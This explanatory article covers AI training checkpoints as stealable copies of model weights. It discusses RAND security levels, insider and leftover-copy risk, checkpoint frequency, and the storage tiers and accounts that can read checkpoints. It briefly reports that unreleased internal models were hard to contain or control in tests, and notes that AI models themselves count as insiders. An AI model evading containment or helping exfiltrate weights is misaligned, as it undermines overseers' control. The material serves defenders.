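# Training checkpoints as copies of model weights that can be stolen

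## What a training checkpoint contains and why every copy matters

A training checkpoint is a saved state of an AI model that is still in training. Developers save checkpoints regularly so that they can restart the run after a crash, and they copy some of them for testing, further training and everyday use. Every checkpoint holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone who obtains a complete one can run the model without its developer's knowledge. A thief needs only one checkpoint, and a single training run can leave many of them on several storage systems.

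### Weights, training and the reason for saving

A large language model consists of an architecture, which specifies the calculations to perform, and a list of numbers called weights. The program converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The architecture takes a modest amount of code. The weights, which nobody writes by hand, number in the hundreds of billions or more in a leading model.

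The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in steps. At each step, the computers run a batch of text through the model, measure how far off its predictions were, and calculate a gradient for each weight, which indicates whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error. An algorithm called the optimizer then uses the gradients to change every weight a little. A large run repeats these steps for weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic.

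These GPUs need one another's results at every step, so one failure can halt the whole run and erase whatever existed only in memory. Developers therefore save checkpoints regularly. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Microsoft system for faster checkpointing, points out that the GPU time lost in a crash is, on average, half the time between two saves multiplied by the number of GPUs that must redo the work.

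### What is in the file

The weights alone are not enough to resume a run as if nothing had happened. Most large runs use an optimizer named Adam, which keeps two statistics for each weight: a running average of its gradients, *m*, and a running average of their squares, *v*. With *w* for the weight, *η* for the overall step size and *ε* for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is roughly

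$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The average *m* smooths out noise from individual batches, and dividing by the square root of *v* makes step sizes more even between weights with large and small gradients. A run that restarted without these statistics would take badly scaled steps until it had rebuilt them.

There is also a second copy of the weights. Most training arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, two bytes each, because they are fast and compact. But single updates are tiny, and in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a change of less than about 0.2 percent of a weight's value is lost to rounding. Thousands of such changes in a row would leave the weight unchanged. The training software therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight, applies the updates to it, and rounds the result to 16 bits for the next step. *GoCkpt* (2025), which presents another checkpointing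 system, describes this arrangement and notes that Adam's statistics also stay in 32 bits for numerical stability.

The rest of the checkpoint takes up almost no space: a step counter, the schedule for changing the step size during the run, and the current position in the training data, so that the resumed run doesn't repeat or skip text.

The size follows from simple multiplication. For a model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3 model from Meta, it comes to this:

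| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size at 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Master copy (32-bit) | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam's average of gradients (32-bit) | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients (32-bit) | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.67 TB |

Wang and colleagues arrive at the same 14 bytes per weight, and the 10-gigabyte checkpoint of a 0.7-billion-weight model in their tests fits that figure well. Other works give 16 because they include the gradients, which take two bytes per weight. *ZeRO* (2019), the source of this accounting, counts what a GPU must hold in memory during training, but a checkpoint saved after the update doesn't need the gradients. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte convention, so both figures appear in current work without contradicting each other.

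Fourteen bytes per weight is the convention in one training recipe, though, and newer recipes use fewer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a setup that drops the separate 16-bit copy, converts the master weights directly to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers for computation, and can store Adam's statistics in 16 bits. Four bytes for the master weight and two for each of Adam's two statistics make eight bytes per weight, or 3.24 TB for the 405-billion-weight model. *M+Adam* (2026) lists a variant that uses six bytes by keeping even the master weights in 16 bits and rounding updates up or down at random so that small updates are preserved on average. In *FlashOptim* (2026), Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues compress the statistics to 8 bits and report checkpoints less than half the usual size.

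A thief needs far less data than any of these totals, so a checkpoint's size protects it much less than the full 5.67 TB suggests. The optimizer state is only needed to continue training, and the master copy duplicates the working weights at higher precision. Even 0.81 TB overstates the minimum, since models still work tolerably with weights rounded to 4 bits. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND therefore advises defenders to assume 4-bit weights when they estimate how much data an attacker would have to move. At half a byte each, 405 billion weights take up about 0.2 TB, one twenty-eighth of the full checkpoint. RAND would lower the estimate further, to a tenth of the stored size or less, because a fraction of some models might be useful on its own and attackers may find other ways to reduce the data.

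### What a stolen checkpoint is worth

Weights cost far more to produce than to use. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author gave estimated computing costs of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Those were the leading models of 2023 and early 2024. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also avoids the developer's monitoring by running the model on other machines.

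Checkpoints from the same run differ considerably in value. One from the first days holds a model that can do very little, while one from the last day holds almost the finished model. The optimizer state of a half-trained model has some value because it would let a thief continue the run, but the thief would also need thousands of GPUs and the training data. The checkpoint records the run's position in that data but doesn't contain the data itself.

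Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and somewhere in this later phase teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A checkpoint from before the refusal training has no refusals for a thief to remove. This saves the thief only a modest amount of work if, as Nevo believes, anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the guardrails away. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group on protecting AI data centers, made the same point in the talk *Security*. The thief also misses any skills the model learned later. A checkpoint from the end of the first phase, for example, lacks the practice on tasks that supplies much of a current model's skill at programming and research. The worst file to lose is probably one that has all of the model's skills but does not refuse requests. Developers sometimes make such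 "helpful-only" versions on purpose, to test what a model could do in the wrong hands.

Whether the model has already been released matters at least as much. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that the weights of a released model may fetch little. If freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a couple of months, a buyer can wait. A state that tried to sell access to a stolen model would struggle to undercut the original developer, who has more GPUs and lower costs. Banerjee sees more value in a model that its developer uses only internally or is still building, above all if it speeds up AI research, because the thief then gains something no competitor can buy. Banerjee describes this as quick reasoning about motives, and there is no record of prices to check it against. The post also says little about sabotage or terrorism. Nevo argues that a stolen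 model loses value to a country trying to keep pace economically as better models appear, but a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its successor comes out.

Banerjee's condition appears to hold at present. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that both companies have internal models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The report rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but there is public evidence of some of the gap, since an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. That would have mixed effects on the risk of theft, because an internal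 model has fewer outside users and serving systems, but its weights remain exclusive, and so worth stealing, for longer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Improving security before training makes sense because the first checkpoint exists within hours of the start, long before anyone decides about a release.

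### The weaker copy

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. One is "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". RAND groups it with configuration errors and neglected login routes, in a category for attacks that bypass the main security system.

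RAND describes two ways a poorly protected copy of the weights can arise. Someone may make it deliberately, as a backup or for a research team, without the security team knowing about it or spending enough to protect it. Or it may be forgotten and survive by accident, as can happen with leftover training checkpoints and copies that a researcher meant to be temporary. According to RAND, an attacker can then steal the weights by taking that copy, even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

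RAND's supporting cases all concern ordinary data: an employee's stolen laptop with records on 17.5 million veterans and service members, Uber's database backups in a poorly protected test environment, and a memory stick with Heathrow Airport's security plans that someone found in the street. These cases show that stray copies of data get out, but not how often stray checkpoints do. Checkpoints are larger than personnel records, which helps the defender, but training software automatically produces many of them.

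RAND's report defines five security levels (SLs), and the handling of copies changes from one level to the next. RAND matches each level to a class of attacker, which it numbers by "operational capacity" (OC).

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks for, as regards copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Encryption, access control and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; the same rules for every extra copy, with a block on copies that break them or regular searches for such copies |
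| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A small number of centrally managed locations; researchers cannot make further copies on their own |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, with limits built into the hardware on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A network with no outside connection, except for weights in production use |

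The important change comes between SL2 and SL3, when a company must go from searching for untracked copies to preventing them. RAND offers these lists as a rough guide, not a formal standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, and RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. Thiergart also remarked that weights were still sometimes kept on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2.

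Weights are in one way easier to protect than a company's other secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the RAND framework to research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They note that weights are a discrete digital artifact that a company can gather in one place and guard. Weights keep this advantage only while the company keeps them together.

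### Copies, places and people

The number of copies, the number of places that hold them, and the number of people who can read them affect the risk of theft differently.

Suppose a company's main copy has a 1 percent chance of theft in a given year. Suppose there are also ten leftover checkpoints, each on a different system with its own passwords and its own flaws, and each with a 2 percent chance. The figures are invented, and the sum assumes that the systems fail independently of one another. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then one minus the chance that every copy stays safe:

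$$P = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in the year |
|---|---|
| Main copy only | 1.0% |
| Main copy and ten leftovers on ten separate systems | 19.1% |
| The same, with the main copy ten times safer | 18.4% |
| Main copy and five leftovers on five separate systems | 10.5% |
| Main copy and ten leftovers behind one shared control | 3.0% |

Deleting five forgotten files nearly halves the total risk, while a tenfold improvement to the vault barely changes it. In the last row, the ten leftover files share one storage container behind a single control that has a 2 percent chance of failing, so adding an eleventh file there would leave the total at 3 percent. The extra file would increase the size of the loss only if it were a better model than the others.

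The company can expect to lose an average of 0.2 leftover checkpoints a year under either arrangement. Losses are about nine times as frequent when the checkpoints are on separate systems, but each takes only one checkpoint, while the rare failure of a shared control exposes them all. A company might well prefer separate systems for customer records, since each breach exposes less. But when the checkpoints are near-identical copies of one model, the first loss does almost all of the damage, so it is better to keep them behind a shared control, provided that control is at least as good as the ones it replaces.

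Real systems fall somewhere between the two. Ten servers may look separate but accept the same administrator password or depend on the same decryption key, so that one stolen credential opens all of them. This shared weakness adds to the risks each server already carries. A proper count of places should therefore include every control that can fail, and the number of buildings or storage accounts is only a first approximation. Weights also end up in more places for ordinary reasons. RAND lists five settings in which a company may have to protect them: training, research, internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations on a customer's own premises.

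Even when there is only one copy in one place, each person with access adds risk. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Nevo gives the example of 50 employees with full read access, each of whom the chief executive trusts with 98 percent confidence. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 percent (Nevo said 37), so the chance of a leak is about 64 percent. This result depends heavily on the 98 percent figure. At 99.9 percent per person, the chance of a leak drops to 5 percent, but nobody can measure loyalty that finely. Nevo argues that no chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be even 98 percent sure of each of them, given what the weights are worth and that an outsider might bribe, threaten or deceive any of them. Thiergart would also count the AI models themselves as insiders.

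Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible to justify. The SL3 guidelines avoid part of this dispute by setting different limits for different kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Only 20 may make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

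## The Llama 3 training run: how hardware failures set the checkpoint rate

How many checkpoints a training run writes depends mainly on how often its hardware fails and how long each save delays training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually detailed figures on failures during 54 days of training Meta's 405-billion-weight model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or changes to the set-up, and the other 419 were unexpected.

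| Cause of unexpected stop | Number | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7.2% |

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" lists faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of unexpected stops and all GPU problems as 58.7 percent. But its counts give 35.3 percent for faulty GPUs (148 of 419 stops) and 64 percent for all GPU problems. Automation handled nearly all of the stops, and Meta's staff had to do significant manual work only three times. The run spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training.

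### Why one failed GPU stops the rest

Large training jobs are synchronous, meaning all the GPUs move from one step to the next together. In the main phase of the Llama 3 run, each copy of the model was split across a group of 128 GPUs. There were 128 such groups, which processed different text and combined their gradients at the end of each step. When one GPU fails, the others are left waiting for its results.

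The remaining GPUs can't continue without the failed one. To save memory, Meta divided the optimizer state among the groups, so the failed GPU held a piece of that state that no other GPU had. The communication software also normally fixes the list of participating GPUs at the start, so replacing one means that all of them must reconnect. The whole job therefore restarts from the last checkpoint. Much smaller jobs have the same problem. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open 65-billion-weight model on 480 GPUs, with hardware trouble almost every week and a full restart whenever a single GPU failed.

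### The best interval between saves

Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely wastes time on repeating lost work. Engineers usually balance the two with a rule that Young published in 1974 and Daly refined in 2006. Let *T* be the time between saves, *δ* the time for which each save pauses training, and *M* the average time between failures. Saving then takes up a fraction *δ/T* of the run. A failure destroys *T*/2 of work on average, and this happens once every *M*, so the repeated work takes up a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total loss is

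$$L(T)=\frac{\delta}{T}+\frac{T}{2M}$$

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The loss is smallest where the slope of this curve is zero:

$$-\frac{\delta}{T^2}+\frac{1}{2M}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad T^{*}=\sqrt{2\,\delta M}$$

At this interval, saving checkpoints takes as much time as repeating lost work. Restarting after each failure also takes time, but that time doesn't depend on the interval, so it doesn't affect the answer.

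For Llama 3, 54 days are 1,296 hours, and 1,296 hours divided by 419 failures gives an *M* of 3.1 hours. The best interval then depends on the pause:

| Pause per save | Best interval | Checkpoints written in 54 days | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 19 minutes | About 4,000 | 10.4% |
| 1 second | 2.5 minutes | About 31,000 | 1.3% |

With a shorter pause, engineers should therefore save more often. Under the rule, a pause sixty times shorter means saving almost eight times as often (the square root of 60 is 7.7). Such short pauses are realistic because *δ* counts only the time for which training stops, and newer systems finish writing the file in the background.

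The paper's account of the infrastructure doesn't give Meta's actual interval. It mentions only that Meta wanted shorter pauses and more frequent saves. The 90 percent figure suggests that each pause probably lasted less than a minute. One-minute pauses would use up about a tenth of the run even at the best interval, leaving almost nothing for restarts.

In *CHECKMATE*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that saving a checkpoint took 1.2 seconds, based on the 2 terabytes per second that Meta's storage could sustain. They also estimate that a training step took 4.58 seconds, and calculate that the best choice was to save every 32 steps, or about every 2.4 minutes. But at 2 TB per second, the storage could write only 2.4 TB in 1.2 seconds. A full checkpoint at 14 bytes per weight is 5.67 TB and would take 2.8 seconds, which raises the best interval to about four minutes.

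The same paper compares this with a 30-minute interval that it attributes to Meta, but that figure comes from Meta's earlier work on recommendation models. If Meta had saved every 30 minutes during the Llama 3 run, repeating lost work would alone have taken 8 percent of the run's time. Meta would then have had to complete each restart in under four minutes to keep effective training time above 90 percent, so it probably saved more often.

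### Larger clusters fail more often

If every server fails at the same average rate and independently of the others, twice as many servers will fail twice as often. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested this on 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, which together had about 24,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. With *N* servers that each fail *r* times a day, the average time between failures is

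$$M=\frac{1}{N\,r}$$

On the larger cluster, *r* was 6.5 failures per thousand servers per day. A job on 16,384 GPUs uses 2,048 servers, so it should fail about 13 times a day, or once every 1.8 hours. For 131,072 GPUs, Kokolis and colleagues project a failure every 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes.

These projections are accurate to within a factor of a few at best. Over the year, the failure rate on that cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per thousand server-days as drivers, cables and health checks changed. The paper also reports 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, while the average rate would imply about 29 hours. The Llama 3 run had 3.8 failures per thousand server-days, fewer than projected.

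Newer figures from Meta include both lower and higher failure rates. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report only 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs fell from the most common cause to the fourth after Meta fixed particular faults and removed bad GPUs more aggressively. At 100,000 GPUs, however, the paper reports one failure every 18 minutes. With eight GPUs per server, that is 6.4 per thousand servers per day, nearly three times the rate of the smaller job. Failures may grow faster than the number of GPUs, or the larger cluster may just have had more early faults left to fix.

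With one failure every 18 minutes, the Young-Daly rule gives an interval of 6 minutes between saves if each save pauses training for a minute, and 46 seconds if each save pauses it for a second.

### When restarts take longer than the training between them

The rule can leave out restart time because no choice of interval changes it. This works well as long as restarts are short compared with the time between failures. On 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart took up to 10 minutes, even after much work to speed it up. That left 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 percent. One reason was that setting up the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. A larger cluster therefore fails more often and takes longer to recover each time.

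Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, look at what happens when this goes further. They use a formula that includes the restart time *R*:

$$T^{*}=\delta+\sqrt{\delta^{2}+2\,\delta\,(M+R)}$$

In one simulation, a cluster of 600,000 GPUs fails every 5 minutes on average, takes an hour to restart and needs one minute per save. The Young-Daly rule would have it save every 3.2 minutes, while the longer formula gives 12.4 minutes. Each failure already loses an hour to the restart, so repeating a few more minutes of work adds little to the lost time. The choice of interval hardly matters here, because even if saving took no time, the job would train for only about 5 minutes in every 65. With saves 12.4 minutes apart, most attempts would also fail before reaching the next save. In the simulation, a job that relied on checkpoints alone completed at most a few steps in the time that other methods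 needed to finish.

Lee and colleagues deliberately chose harsh conditions, including an hour per restart, which is six times what Meta measured on 98,000 GPUs. Their remedy gives each group of GPUs spare portions of the other groups' training data, so that the remaining groups can fill in for a failed one without a restart. This roughly doubles or triples the computation per step, so it would be worth using only on a cluster that otherwise spends most of its time restarting.

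### How often laboratories really save

Laboratories report longer intervals between checkpoints than the rule would suggest for quick saves. The most complete record is Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers 55 days in the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-weight model, on a cluster with 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, of which 480 were in use at a time. Runs ended abnormally 23 times, about once every 56 hours. In the main phase, each save paused training for an estimated 18 seconds, so the best interval under the rule was 45 minutes, but the team saved every 133.5 minutes.

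That sounds like a large error, but it cost very little. At *k* times the best interval, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(k+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

times its minimum. Tripling the interval therefore raised the loss only from 1.3 to 2.2 percent of running time. Failures also don't arrive as evenly as the rule assumes. Some of the 23 runs ended because an operator stopped them soon after a save, when there was little to lose. For security, the flat curve is good news, since a company that wants to write a third as many files can do so for less than one percent of its computing time, at least at this scale.

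Other figures fall in the same range. On Meta's research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs typically saved every hour. Saves there commonly took five minutes, and with that duration the rule gives an interval of 66 minutes for a job on 4,096 GPUs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FFTrainer*, describe 30 minutes as typical for large language models. Salpekar and colleagues save every 100 steps, or every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds a step. This is far less often than the rule gives for a cluster that fails every 18 minutes, but it works for them because most of their recoveries don't use a stored checkpoint.

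### Recovery without a stored checkpoint

After most failures, the surviving machines still hold nearly all of the training state in memory. Several recent designs keep a current copy of the rest there too, so a replacement machine can fetch what it needs directly from them. Engineers sometimes call this "checkpointless" training.

Checkmate, a system by Bhardwaj and colleagues, makes checkpoints from the gradients that already cross the network at every step. The network switch copies each combined gradient to a separate group of CPU servers, the "shadow cluster". These servers keep their own copy of the weights and optimizer state and apply the same update as the GPUs, so their copy is current after every step. After a failure, the GPUs load that copy and repeat half a step on average. In tests on 12 GPU servers, with models of up to 13 billion weights, training ran about as fast as with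 no checkpoints.

Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that a run like Llama 3's would need 128 shadow servers. Their prototype doesn't yet support training that divides the optimizer state among GPUs, as Meta's training did, but they suggest that in such a run the switch could duplicate the updated weights themselves.

FFTrainer instead stores backups in the training machines' memory. Many of the machines hold identical data, so the system backs up only what is unique to each one. At every step, it sends this unique data to a neighboring machine while the training network is idle. It transfers the shared data only when a machine needs to recover. On 128 GPUs, Zhao and colleagues cut the recovery time from about 1,000 seconds to 29.

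Salpekar and colleagues keep 10 to 20 replicas of the training state, each spread over thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its own replica stops. To rejoin, that replica copies the state at the end of the last step from a healthy replica while the healthy replicas work on the next step. For that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the sum of the other replicas' gradients, and applies the same update, so it ends up with the same weights. On 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful work from 44 to 80 percent.

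| Design | Files in persistent storage | Live copies in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow cluster (Checkmate) | No regular files needed for ordinary GPU failures | A full set of weights and optimizer state on separate CPU servers |
| Backup to neighbors (FFTrainer) | No regular files of the full state; shared data saved only during recovery | Each machine's unique state in a neighbor's memory |
| Replicas (Meta) | One full checkpoint every 100 steps | 10 to 20 full sets of weights and optimizer state on GPUs, plus a temporary copy in CPU memory during recovery |

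All of these designs still need stored checkpoints, because a power cut across the whole site would erase every live copy. Meta keeps its regular checkpoints for that case. The designs do remove the need to write a file every few minutes to guard against GPU failures. At one failure every 18 minutes and a one-minute pause per checkpoint, the Young-Daly rule would produce about 13,000 checkpoints in 54 days, compared with about 2,300 when saving every 100 steps.

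A live copy, unlike a file, disappears when the job ends, so nobody can leave it behind in an old storage account, which is one way RAND says poorly protected copies arise. But disk encryption doesn't protect a live copy, and an intruder with administrator rights on a running machine may be able to read it from memory.

The shadow cluster probably adds the most risk. It puts a complete, constantly updated copy of the model on machines that would otherwise hold no weights, and those machines need the same protection as the GPU servers. The other two designs mostly use machines that already hold weights. The Llama 3 run already had 128 copies of the working weights in GPU memory. All three designs need a channel through which one machine sends training state to another on request. Meta's version uses HTTP, the protocol of ordinary web traffic. The defender has to make sure that only machines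 in the training job can request that state.

### Written is not the same as retained

A training job needs only the latest complete checkpoint to recover from an ordinary crash, so the company can delete each checkpoint once the next one is saved. A run could therefore write 31,000 checkpoints and never hold more than two at a time, the last complete one and the one in progress. Although failures drive the number of checkpoints written, the number kept depends on what the company decides to delete.

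A thief who gets into the storage system can steal only the checkpoints that the company has kept. Saving more often makes the newest one slightly more recent, but in a run that lasts months, it hardly matters whether that checkpoint is 2 minutes old or 19. Very frequent saving even forces a company to delete checkpoints, because 31,000 of them at 5.67 TB each would take up 177 petabytes, about three quarters of the 240 petabytes of storage that Meta had built for Llama 3. The 4,000 checkpoints of the slower schedule would need 23 petabytes, about a tenth of that storage, so a company could easily keep them all.

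Something similar seems to have happened with Solar Open. Lablup counted 523 saves of about 1.3 TB each over 55 days, or about 680 TB in total. Storage use grew by about 510 TB in that time, which Lablup attributes mainly to accumulating checkpoints. That growth equals roughly 390 checkpoints, three quarters of all those written, although only 23 runs had ended abnormally. The estimate is rough because other files also took up space and deletions of older data would hide some of the growth.

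Silent data corruption justifies keeping some older checkpoints. A GPU can miscalculate without crashing, and every checkpoint saved afterward may contain damaged weights, so the team needs one from before the error. Meta counted six cases of this in the Llama 3 run. In the later job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven machines after investigations that took from hours to several days. Live copies of the weights are little help because the same errors can reach them within a step. Keeping one checkpoint a day for a week would cover an investigation of several days, so a company needs seven files for this rather than thousands.

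## TierCheck and similar systems: a checkpoint's path from GPU memory to remote storage

A checkpoint can exist in half a dozen places even if the company deletes it within the hour. Large training jobs commonly save checkpoints in the background while training continues (asynchronous checkpointing). The checkpoint goes first to the memory of the host, the server that contains the GPU, and from there to another server's memory, a disk or a remote storage service. Each of these is a storage tier, and the later tiers are slower but survive more kinds of failure.

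*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps copies of checkpoints in three places, because different failures destroy different copies. If only the training software crashes, the latest checkpoint is still in the machine's own memory. If the machine fails, that copy is lost and the job needs one from another machine. A power cut to a whole rack of machines can erase both, leaving only the copy in remote storage.

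### From the GPU to the host's memory

Saves usually start after a fixed number of training steps. The sample code in the Amazon Web Services guide *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* saves to memory every 10 steps and to the S3 storage service every 50. Some systems also save when a fault occurs, so they create copies at unscheduled times. Huawei's *Restoring Checkpoint Transmission on the Parameter Plane* describes one such save, a "dying gasp" checkpoint, which limits the lost work to a single step.

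*DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies the live training state straight from the GPU to host memory. Making a second copy inside the GPU would be quickest, but GPUs rarely have room for one. The weights and optimizer state don't change until the optimizer's update at the end of each training step, so the system can copy them while the GPUs calculate the gradients. If the copy isn't finished when the update is due, the optimizer waits.

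The copy goes into "pinned" memory, which the operating system can't move or swap out to disk. This lets the GPU write to it directly and keeps stray copies out of swap files. In a test with a 7-billion-weight model, copying one GPU's share to the host took 0.6 seconds, and writing it from there to shared storage took 3.8 seconds. The default method of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, took 1.9 and 16.1 seconds, and training stopped during both steps. In tests that saved at every training step, on up to 256 GPUs, Maurya and colleagues cut total running time by a factor of up to 2.2 compared with the best earlier systems.

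The job needs the copy in host memory for only a few seconds, but the data can stay there much longer. The system reserves 80 GB on each machine, enough for roughly one checkpoint, and reuses that space for every save. The published design has no step that wipes that space, so the data probably remain until the next save overwrites them.

Reflection, a company that trains openly downloadable models, uses a similar method in production. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 501-billion-weight model, at first on 6,144 GPUs. In that phase, a full checkpoint was 7.7 TB and the team saved one every 250 steps. During later reinforcement learning, in which the model practiced tasks and learned from the results, a checkpoint was 14.5 TB and the team saved one every 2 steps. A separate program on each machine shares the pinned memory with the training job and writes the files.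 It keeps running if the job crashes, so it can finish writing a checkpoint that has already reached host memory.

The training job, the checkpointing program and anyone with administrator rights on the machine can read this copy. Other software may use the same memory service. LMCache's *SageMaker Hyperpod* explains how to connect LMCache, a tool that stores intermediate results for models in use, to the service that Amazon's tiered checkpointing installs. If programs share the service, the defender has to make sure it keeps their data separate.

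### A copy on a neighboring machine

*Gemini*, a 2023 paper on a checkpointing system unrelated to Google's models, proposed recovering from checkpoints held in the training machines' host memory because remote storage is slow to read. A machine that fails loses the contents of its memory, so the system needs to place checkpoints where they are likely to survive.

TierCheck arranges the machines in a ring, and each one sends its part of the checkpoint to the next, which is in the same rack. This is faster than sending data between racks, but a rack failure will destroy both copies. Han and colleagues accept that risk because such failures are rare. The software sends the data in chunks of at most 256 MiB, spread over many training steps. If the transfer isn't finished when the next full save is due, training pauses until it is.

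Cloud providers now sell similar systems. AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing* describes a background program that stores checkpoints in the cluster's memory and copies them to adjacent machines. Google's version has a component called the Replicator, which picks a near neighbor for speed and a far one that is less likely to fail at the same time, according to *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025). If two machines already hold identical data, the Replicator pairs them and skips the copy.

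These copies take up a lot of memory. For GPUs with one neighbor, Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* tells customers to reserve 6.6 times the size of a machine's own part of the checkpoint. That is enough for six parts plus a 10% margin, although a machine may hold fewer at any moment.

Storing a checkpoint copy on a neighboring machine that already holds other parts of the model adds little risk of theft, unless that machine also runs other jobs or has weaker security.

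### Disks, shared storage and other regions

Some systems next write the checkpoint to a disk inside the machine. Mazzie (2026), in *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing*, says this takes one to two seconds, but notes that the job must copy some checkpoints elsewhere in case the machine fails. Mishra (2025), in *Towards building flexible efficient and resilient training*, suggests moving checkpoints from memory to the local disk, then to a shared file system and finally to object storage. TierCheck skips the local disk and sends data from memory directly to the other tiers. This helps security because a local disk keeps its data when the power is off.

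Every machine in a cluster can typically open files on the shared file system, so this tier often has the most readers. Evaluation jobs and researchers may need the same files as the training job. TierCheck's test wrote to Lustre, a file system common in supercomputing, as did the test by Maurya and colleagues. Reflection used NFS, a standard way to share files over a network. A checkpoint on the shared file system lasts until a person or a clean-up rule deletes it.

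A timer usually triggers the upload to object storage, and Google Cloud recommends an interval of 30 minutes or more. Its software adds backups to the storage bucket but never changes or deletes them, so the customer is responsible for removing old ones.

Several accounts may be able to read the bucket. Google's checkpointing software needs an account that can read and write files. Google's guide to the software also has an optional step that gives read access to the project's default machine account. Virtual machines use that account unless someone assigns another, so this could let machines unrelated to training read the checkpoints. Companies that copy from a shared file system on a schedule add another account. Google Cloud's guide to backing up and restoring Parallelstore data gives the file system's service account the Storage Admin role on the bucket, which allows much more than uploading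 files.

To protect against the loss of a whole data center, a company can also set a rule on the bucket that copies every new file to a second region. The storage service makes these copies without involving the training job, so the checkpointing software may have no record of them. The second bucket has its own permissions and deletion rules.

### How TierCheck saves and deletes

By default, TierCheck saves a base checkpoint containing the full training state every 50 steps. Between base checkpoints, it records the gradients of every step in compressed form. It keeps only about the largest 1 percent of gradients for large blocks of weights, and rounds all gradients to 8 bits for small blocks. To recover, the job loads the latest base checkpoint and applies the recorded gradients in order.

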